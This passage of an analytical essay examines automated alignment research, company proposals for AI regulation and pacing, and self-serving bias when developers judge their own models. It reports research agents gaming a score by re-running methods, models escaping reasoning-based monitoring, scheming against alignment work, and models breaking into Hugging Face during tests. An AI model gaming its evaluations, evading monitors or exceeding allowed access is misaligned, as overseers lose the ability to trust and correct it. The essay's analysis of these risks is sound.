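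Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper focuses on the earlier part of the process. Shah and colleagues want AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by pointing out flaws or debating another model. An outside reviewer with access to the models could use the same methods.

### Experiments with automated researchers

In 2026 Anthropic began to test how much alignment research its models could already do. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that were helping to build their successors could also help to align them. In the underlying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers, but they were working towards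 a numerical score.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, checked the score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

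The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

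The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic compared the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but it also wrote that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The repaired models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the ability test was too coarse to reject a drop of that size. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by re-running the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the results better.

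In a test closer to the chain, the researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap in a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

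*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which agents worked on questions without a score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble the expected data. The agents, again running Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

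The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and when automated reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of rethinking it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was given one of the two questions. Two papers are a very small sample, the authors knew they were scoring AI-written work, and more capable models have appeared since. Still, the same model did well in Anthropic's study and badly in this one, and the most obvious difference is that in Anthropic's study someone had already decided what counted as success.

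Neither study shows whether people could safely rely on research by systems smarter than themselves. In Anthropic's study, benchmarks identified the good methods, and in the independent test, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew more than the agents. The automated reviewers in that test made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, which gives some support to OpenAI's belief that evaluating work is easier than producing it. But both papers they reviewed were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the automated reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

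### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Alignment research includes many judgements for which people have no reliable test, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment predicts good behaviour in the world. If developers train agents to win human approval on such questions, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. In most sciences later experiments expose errors, but an error in alignment research might go unnoticed until a developer releases a misaligned system.

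They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose that three tests would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's misses have a cause common to all three, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance that all three miss it is about 5%, fifty times higher. Agents that share the same weights and training are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of their experiments may provide much less evidence than they appear to.

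Companies have some protection against this because they can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic thinks reading it caught most of the cheating in its study. But Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing" as models get better at managing their own reasoning. He also observed that current training improves easily measured skills faster than others. If that continues, automated researchers will speed up the building of AI more than the judgements its safety depends on.

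Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely if people learn to evaluate the research, deal with AI systems that scheme against it, and devote enough time, compute and staff to it. He considers failure on any of these "unfortunately plausible".

### MIRI's objection

A MIRI staff member raised a more basic problem in a response to OpenAI's 2025 safety statement. Alignment is so difficult that a system able to solve it might already be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to do either, or whether there is any gap between the two levels, so a company trying to build a system that can solve alignment may first build a dangerous one that it does not yet know how to align. The staff member concludes that the company must show that its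 plan will not kill everyone before it goes ahead, and that critics do not have to prove that it will.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". But it argued that a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that such a system should be easier to align than a general one. In 2025 it wrote that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

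The 2026 studies weaken the objection for limited kinds of help. Models can already find useful fixes for known failures, and they have not caused a catastrophe. But MIRI's author was writing about systems that could solve the whole problem, and the rejected papers suggest that such systems are still some way off. One incident suggests that dangerous abilities in one field can arrive well before good research judgement. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could already do serious harm on their own, at a time when agents still needed frequent help with research tasks.

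OpenAI published two statements on 6 September that differ on the burden of proof. *Research acceleration* promises that OpenAI will respond, if necessary by stopping, "whenever we find" that going ahead poses an unacceptable risk, so someone has to find the risk first. It adds that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Pachocki went further, writing that confidence in safety must limit the growth of AI systems and that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. MIRI's author would still object that OpenAI decides how much confidence is enough, but Pachocki has accepted much of the author's argument about the burden of proof.

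### If outsiders had the same systems

Researchers outside the companies can also use AI research assistants. In 2022 OpenAI planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that became useful for their work. Some of this access has come through ordinary sales. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, used commercially available models in their study. Anthropic has also published the software that ran its automated researchers, so others can repeat the experiments. An agent in those experiments cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human participants.

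| Part of the work | What outsiders would need | Do they have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fixes for known failures in small models | A capable released model and a modest amount of compute | Yes |
| Open-ended alignment research | Models with better judgement, and enough compute for long experiments | Partly. They can use released models |
| Aligning the next frontier model | Access to that model during training | Generally no |
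| Judging whether the next model is safe | Access to the model and the evidence, and independence from its developer | Only as far as each company allows |

Outsiders could therefore take over much of the researcher's role. An independent institute would also have the advantage of being able to use agents from several companies, which would make it less likely that every agent shares the same blind spot. In the later stages that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the human researchers resemble a funding body that assesses other people's projects and decides which to support. A public institute could do that job at least as well as the company whose model is under review.

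The companies would keep a head start, because each link in the chain needs the newest agent and a developer can use that agent for months before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Harder failures may also require many long training runs, which few outsiders could afford. Giving outsiders early access and compute would solve much of this, but they could also use the agents to build more capable AI. That risk is a good reason to choose recipients carefully, though a company could also use it as an excuse not to help its competitors.

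With such access, the companies would still build the systems, because somebody has to train them and apply the fixes. But they would have a much weaker claim to lead the research, and the method doesn't require them to be the judges. Bowman wrote his plan for "Anthropic (or another similarly positioned AI developer)", so even his version does not depend on one particular company. He also hoped that once AI far surpassed people, Anthropic would help hand the remaining big decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy. But he expected that by then the company would probably already have made its most important decisions, including whether its automated researchers had solved alignment.

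## When the companies ask governments to set the pace

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law that would give the US government a larger part in judging developers' models. The proposals came out eight days apart and differ most on whether an official could block a release, a power that would mean developers were no longer the only judges of their models.

### The proposals of June 2026

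In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about binding rules. In 2023 and 2024 he feared that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices. By June he thought the dangers were clear, mainly because the model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding weaknesses in software. He now wanted outside testing of every frontier model, and a government with the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

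Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to the company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). They would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three dangers worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

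The summary is milder than the essay on testing. Amodei described mandatory testing by a qualified third party, but in the summary the developer tests its own models and hires at least one independent evaluator to review the results.

OpenAI had published its own framework on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reprinted it with comments on each provision. OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". It wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models before release, and an independent auditor to check each large developer once a year. But under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, and they would help it design the tests.

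The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, and Khan thinks the greatest danger is the timing. Congress could cancel the state laws in a single vote, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so there might be no working rules for some years. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Dean Ball, who by July was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that leaving the tests to a civilian agency would have the advantage of keeping the system from becoming "a licensing regime".

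On 8 June Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development. Their reason, a good one, was that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". They did not say which countries would belong, what the organisation could inspect or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause a few days earlier.

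### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July employees of the frontier companies began signing a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signature list from 28 July, saved on a code-sharing site (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. So did Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Rohin Shah, who led its 2025 safety paper. Altman and Hassabis do not appear among the executives at the head of the list.

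The signatures were personal and did not bind the companies, but they show that support for pacing reached the people who run research at all four. Almost half the signatures came from Anthropic, which is far smaller than Google, so pacing was probably much more popular at Anthropic.

Amodei's September essay took its title from the letter. In it, he defined pacing as building AI at "a balanced rate" that, without halting training, gives companies time to make their models safe and lets outside evaluators confirm that they are. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By September, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

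The Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first alone by admitting embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He warned that parts of this would be "legally challenging", since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and he asked for government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while they waited for legislation. In the third step, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance.

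Six days earlier, Pachocki of OpenAI had asked for something similar. He wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", and suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. These positions are consistent if he expects OpenAI to slow down only when its rivals do.

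### A speed limit and a power to stop training

In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers with five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it in-house, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents.
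- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
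- An agency would set standards of safety and security for each level of capability, and block the training or release of models that did not meet them.

The waiting period is the "speed limit" that most news reports covered. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027. It could use the model for safety research at once, but the model could not help build its successor until 2 March under a 60-day rule, or 1 April under a 90-day rule. People and older models could continue that work in the meantime, so the rule would slow the cycle without stopping it. The rule is meant to give researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents such voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

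The power over training and internal use is the larger change, because in June the government could have blocked only a release, and a developer could still have run a dangerous model in its own data centres. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls the new power "something close to a license to train". Amodei had considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

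He has not proposed figures for the thresholds, and much would depend on them. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they are strong enough. He thinks Meta or xAI could easily write a risk report that met the letter of such a law, as could Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI will publish its own figures. Companies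 can compare perplexity figures only if they all test on the same text, and Altman and Brockman named no regulator who could require that. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has long favoured international institutions. In 2025 he called for a research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also wanted an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a wider body in which many countries would help decide how people use the systems. If governments built all this, Google would contribute to the last stage of AGI development but would not control it. Hassabis raised these ideas in interviews, and they were much less detailed than Anthropic's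 framework.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in August 2026 that Hassabis and Amodei were behind a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the remark. Sacks opposes the plan, so Hassabis might describe it differently.

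Reports differ somewhat on how Hassabis reacted to the September essay. Alberto, of the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, counts him among the executives who supported Amodei's proposal, but Outlook India reported that Google's leaders were still stressing acceleration. Hassabis may well favour a coordinated slowdown while Google competes as hard as before. That month, according to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

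### Who would write, measure, pay and halt

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who measures | Who pays the evaluators | Who can halt training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Congress and an agency | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work | The developer hires them | Only the developer. The government can block a release |
| OpenAI's federal framework, June | Congress. CAISI and the developers design the tests | CAISI, and a private auditor once a year | Taxpayers fund CAISI, and developers hire the auditors | Only the developer |
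| OpenAI's international organisation, June | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Perhaps the organisation, if governments gave it that power |
| Amodei's principles, November | Congress and an agency. States may go further | Officials or licensed private testers | Taxpayers pay officials. Unclear for private testers | The agency |
| OpenAI's shared standards, November | The developers, though Altman says society must decide the limits | Each developer | Unclear | Each developer |

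None of the proposals for a law depends on the company that wrote it. Congress could enact Anthropic's framework even if Anthropic closed tomorrow, and would lose only a source of expertise and a working example. The proposals would work just as well with another company in the author's place, because the same rules would bind any developer of that size. In these respects, the companies do not give themselves a central role.

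The proposals differ much more sharply on whether the government could overrule a company. Under Amodei's November principles, an agency could stop Anthropic from training a model that Anthropic considered safe. Under OpenAI's federal framework, the government could find a model dangerous but could not block its release, although the company might later face lawsuits.

Even under the strictest version, governments would replace the companies only as judges. Amodei still expects Anthropic to build advanced AI, and an automated AI researcher is still the first of OpenAI's three goals. The geopolitical part of Amodei's plan also depends on particular actors, in this case the United States and its democratic allies. He wants them to stay ahead, so the plan would fail by its own standards if China took their place.

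The companies would also keep some influence over the rules. Anthropic said in June that it would put substantial money behind its legislative proposals, and it has circulated sample legislation in Congress, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Khan warns that legislators need enough expertise of their own to do more than approve what a company has written. She also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could probably assess them all itself, perhaps more quickly and independently than private firms hired by the developers.

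### Whether pacing costs the leaders their lead

Amodei claimed in September that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage is plausible if every company slows down together. If a rival is three months behind Anthropic and both start working at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's current position, so Anthropic's lead in calendar time doubles.

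With a capability threshold, by contrast, the first company to reach it has to wait until its safeguards are good enough, and the others can catch up in the meantime. The waiting period would also mainly affect the company with the most capable model. The forms of pacing Amodei prefers would therefore put a leader at more of a disadvantage, and he favored them when Anthropic was among the leaders.

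The national half is harder to defend. He hopes slowing down will gain a year or two, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay that long would use up the lead if Chinese developers kept up their present speed. He proposes to slow them as well, through limits on chip exports, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Slower progress at the American frontier would also leave Chinese developers less to copy.

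Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that Chinese companies can get enough computing power without the restricted chips, and notes that they released the weights of new flagship models almost every month in 2026. Amodei's claim is fairly safe for a delay of 60 to 90 days, which older models can partly make up for. For a delay of a year or more, it depends on export controls working much better than they have so far, or on an agreement with China.

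### Replies from governments

Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have moved a little since then. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

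In the United States, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

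Some legislators want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. The ban would overrule every frontier developer on whether companies should keep building, a question Amodei wants to keep open.

### What the companies did about actual bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate catastrophic AI risk. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Amodei asked for changes in one public letter and, after the bill was amended, wrote in a second that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal,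 and Google also raised objections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Later state bills were less demanding. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three. OpenAI was less supportive at first. While California was considering SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with the European code of practice, or an agreement with a federal agency, in place of separate state rules.

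By June 2026, OpenAI was describing the three laws as an "emerging consensus" on which Congress should build (*A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, 2026). This was a real change in what the company would accept, but it still preferred a single federal law, which would end the states' power to go further on the same risks.

The substance of Anthropic's position changed more. It had doubts about SB 1047, then supported disclosure laws, and now wants an agency that can stop a training run. It thinks Congress should not displace state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. In November Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and said he had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to cancel state AI laws without replacing them. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules.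 A company that mainly wanted predictable regulation would be unlikely to ask for both continued liability and rules that could differ across 50 states.

### Incumbents and the stock market

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He later described the company's proposed tests as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He thinks the delays would hurt start-ups and help China. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, argues that the large companies can afford the lawyers and would write the rules. Critics on the left are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

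Sacks is right to worry about approval queues. Amodei himself complains that new drugs spend seven or eight years in the approval process, and wants to shorten it. OpenAI's deadline for CAISI would avoid such delays, but only by allowing untested models to be released.

Anthropic's published conditions on revenue and research spending would exempt nearly all start-ups. Hot Air objects that the sample legislation Anthropic circulated sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, although today's frontier models use about a hundred times as much and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. The objection is a good one if that draft lacks the conditions on revenue and research spending. Khan argues that under OpenAI's framework, a growing company would still face the full cost of audits just as it reached the frontier. That might discourage a few well-funded challengers, which would give incumbents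 some protection, but much less than Sacks alleges.

Hot Air also claims that the outside evaluators all belong to Anthropic's social and financial circle. This is an exaggeration, but the field is small, and many of its members have known one another for years. Amodei would allow the government to supply the evaluators directly, which would resolve the objection if legislators chose that option.

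Le Pogam also complains that Amodei proposes ways to control AI but none to control the officials who would have power over it. This overlooks much of what Amodei wrote. His June essay has a section on the abuse of state power, and he asked for safeguards against political favouritism in the testing regime. In November he wanted a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model. Such safeguards might not hold against a determined president.

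The timing has also attracted suspicion. OpenAI announced a confidential application to list its shares on the day it published its June plan, according to *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026). Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration statement before Amodei's September essay, and some readers took the essay for marketing. The November essay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that they rose 5% that day, but the shares were volatile in their first fortnight, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the proposals.

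A reputation for care may help sell shares, and a company about to list has good reason to publish an account of its purpose. But Amodei asked the US Senate for regulation in July 2023, more than three years before the listing, so the listing can't explain why he holds the view. Alberto, who thinks Amodei is mostly honest, makes a similar point. A law that lets an agency stop Anthropic's training is also an odd thing to advertise to investors, unless they expect it to restrain rivals just as much. The timing may explain some of the publicity around the proposals, but it isn't a reason to think a power to halt training is a bad idea.

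## Belief, selection and interest as explanations

Some critics read Amodei's essays as marketing for a share sale, while his defenders reply that he held the same views years earlier. The two sides disagree about why a company would give itself a central role in its plan for advanced AI. People have offered four explanations, all of which fit the published plans, so telling them apart means asking what a company would do if its circumstances changed.

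### What each explanation predicts

According to the belief explanation, a company gives itself the role it does because its leaders sincerely believe, for example, that powerful AI is coming anyway and that safety research needs frontier models. If this is right, leaders who came to think that outsiders could do the research equally well would give the company a smaller part, even if this cost them money.

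The selection explanation is that people who already accept the premises found frontier developers, join them and stay, while people who reject the premises go elsewhere. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that people who really understood the danger did not start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves that things would be fine. They say they know this because they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. They also point out that people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a company. If selection is the main cause, people's views should change little when they join, and colleagues should agree with one another much more than equally well-informed outsiders do.

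Motivated reasoning means unknowingly weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one has an interest in. If it is at work, people's views should move in the direction their job rewards after they take it, and their reasons may change while their conclusion stays the same. In a possible example from Yudkowsky and Soares, AI researchers now often say that they must build superintelligence before China does, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. The example is suggestive but weak, because Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than they were in 2015, and a new reason can be an honest response to new facts.

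According to the constraint explanation, the leaders' beliefs hardly matter, because investors and suppliers of computing power leave no other plan open to a company that wants to stay at the frontier. If this is right, companies with similar funding needs would behave alike, and a new chief executive with different convictions would soon make much the same decisions as the old one.

| Explanation | Why the company is at the centre | What would count against it |
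|---|---|---|
| Belief | Its leaders think the premises are true | The premises fail and the company keeps the same role |
| Selection | People who accept the premises are the ones who join | Recruits arrive sceptical and are converted |
| Motivated reasoning | Having the role makes the premises look stronger | Views stay the same after people join, or move against their interest |
| Constraint | Investors and suppliers would abandon a company with another plan | A company gives up a large part of its role and keeps its funding |

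### How all four can be true at once

An invented example shows how selection and motivated reasoning can combine. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers think a careful company should build at the frontier. One in ten of these joins such a company, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The company then has 20 believers and 8 sceptics, so 71% of its staff hold this view, compared with 20% of the profession, although nobody has changed their mind. If two of the sceptics later change their minds because they like their work and own shares, the figure rises to 79%. Someone who surveyed only the staff could not tell how much of this agreement came from each cause without knowing what each person thought before joining.

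Belief and constraint can both be part of the explanation. The 20 believers may have had good reasons for their view, and the company may by now have signed contracts for computing power that it can pay for only by selling its best models. In that case, belief explains why the founders began, and the contracts would make it hard to stop. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not necessarily evidence against another. How much each contributes may differ between a founder and a recent recruit.

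### What a motive does to an argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a smoker, and people used his work to argue that the evidence did not necessarily show that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Fisher's smoking may explain why he found this argument attractive, but medical evidence, not his smoking, showed that it was wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's revenue does not make it false that some safety research needs large models.

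An author's motive matters more when readers have to trust the author's knowledge and judgement than when they can check the reasons themselves. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic based its forecast of human-level AI partly on trends in computing power, which it described as "available to anyone", and partly on what many of its staff felt those trends would lead to. It called these feelings "informed intuition" and said that most of the internal disagreement was about this intuition. Readers can judge the trends without considering Anthropic's interests, but the intuition deserves less weight if the people who have it would gain from its being right.

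Outsiders have to take the companies' word for much of what matters most in their plans. They often cannot check whether a safeguard is good enough, how fast a company's research is accelerating, whether its rivals would be more reckless, or whether its leaders can be trusted. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic's plan was not inherently doomed but relied heavily on trusting the company's leaders. When a company stands to gain from its plan, readers have a reason to give its assurances less weight and to look for considerations that even a sincere author might have left out.

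This discount applies to critics too. Someone who has spent years warning that AI will kill everyone has a reputation that depends on the danger being real. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a forum post, accuses the companies of seeking power and money and of disclosing too little. A Google DeepMind employee replied that one could easily make many of the same charges against individual safety researchers. The post's author agreed but thought the charges were less worrying against people with far less money and power. That difference is a good reason to watch the companies more closely, but not to trust their critics' judgement more. Outsiders can also be too suspicious. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich proposed the term "naive cynicism" for the habit of expecting more self-serving bias in other people than they have.

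### An experiment in taking sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether a person's position by itself changes their judgement. They gave pairs of students a legal case to settle, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to represent the motorcyclist and the other to represent the driver. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages.

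A judge had read the same material and decided how much to award. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree. According to the economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to the students, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side paid $25,000 in fees.

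The experimenters varied only when students learned their side. Some learned it before reading the case, and others only after reading it and writing down their guesses of the award. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late. In the first group, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. In the second group the gap was about $7,000, which must have been due to chance, because nobody knew their side when they guessed. The students who knew their sides had apparently read the same testimony differently. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely the same results.

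In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling people about the bias had not helped in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

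Reading the evidence before learning one's side does not always prevent bias. In a mock Supreme Court exercise reported by Spamann (2024), more than 50% of the law students assigned to the petitioner, the party bringing the case, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the other side. The gap was larger when students learned their side only 30 minutes before the argument than when they learned it five days earlier, before they had started reading. The 1995 result may differ because Babcock and her colleagues had students write down a judgement before they had a side. People may find it easier to read evidence selectively than to abandon an estimate they have already made.

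### What carries over to companies

The 1995 experiment is strong evidence that a position can bias honest people. The students were assigned sides at random, so their characters and earlier opinions cannot explain the difference between the sides. Half an hour and a few dollars were enough to produce it, whereas people at a frontier developer may spend years in their position and hold shares worth a fortune. They would lose everything if AI killed them, which gives them a powerful reason to be accurate. But *Role Induced Bias in Court* describes experiments in which people who had played a prosecutor or defence lawyer were still biased when they stood to earn a substantial sum for an accurate prediction. They were also biased after they had given up the role, so former employees may still be biased by their old position.

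Babcock and Loewenstein's field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, reviewed in their *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), found self-serving judgements of fairness in real organisations as well. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes a closer parallel to the companies' role as judge. An auditor who has told a client how much her firm can help it succeed is likely to remember those arguments when she has to report on whether the client will survive. Similarly, a company that explains to investors why its next model will succeed must also decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

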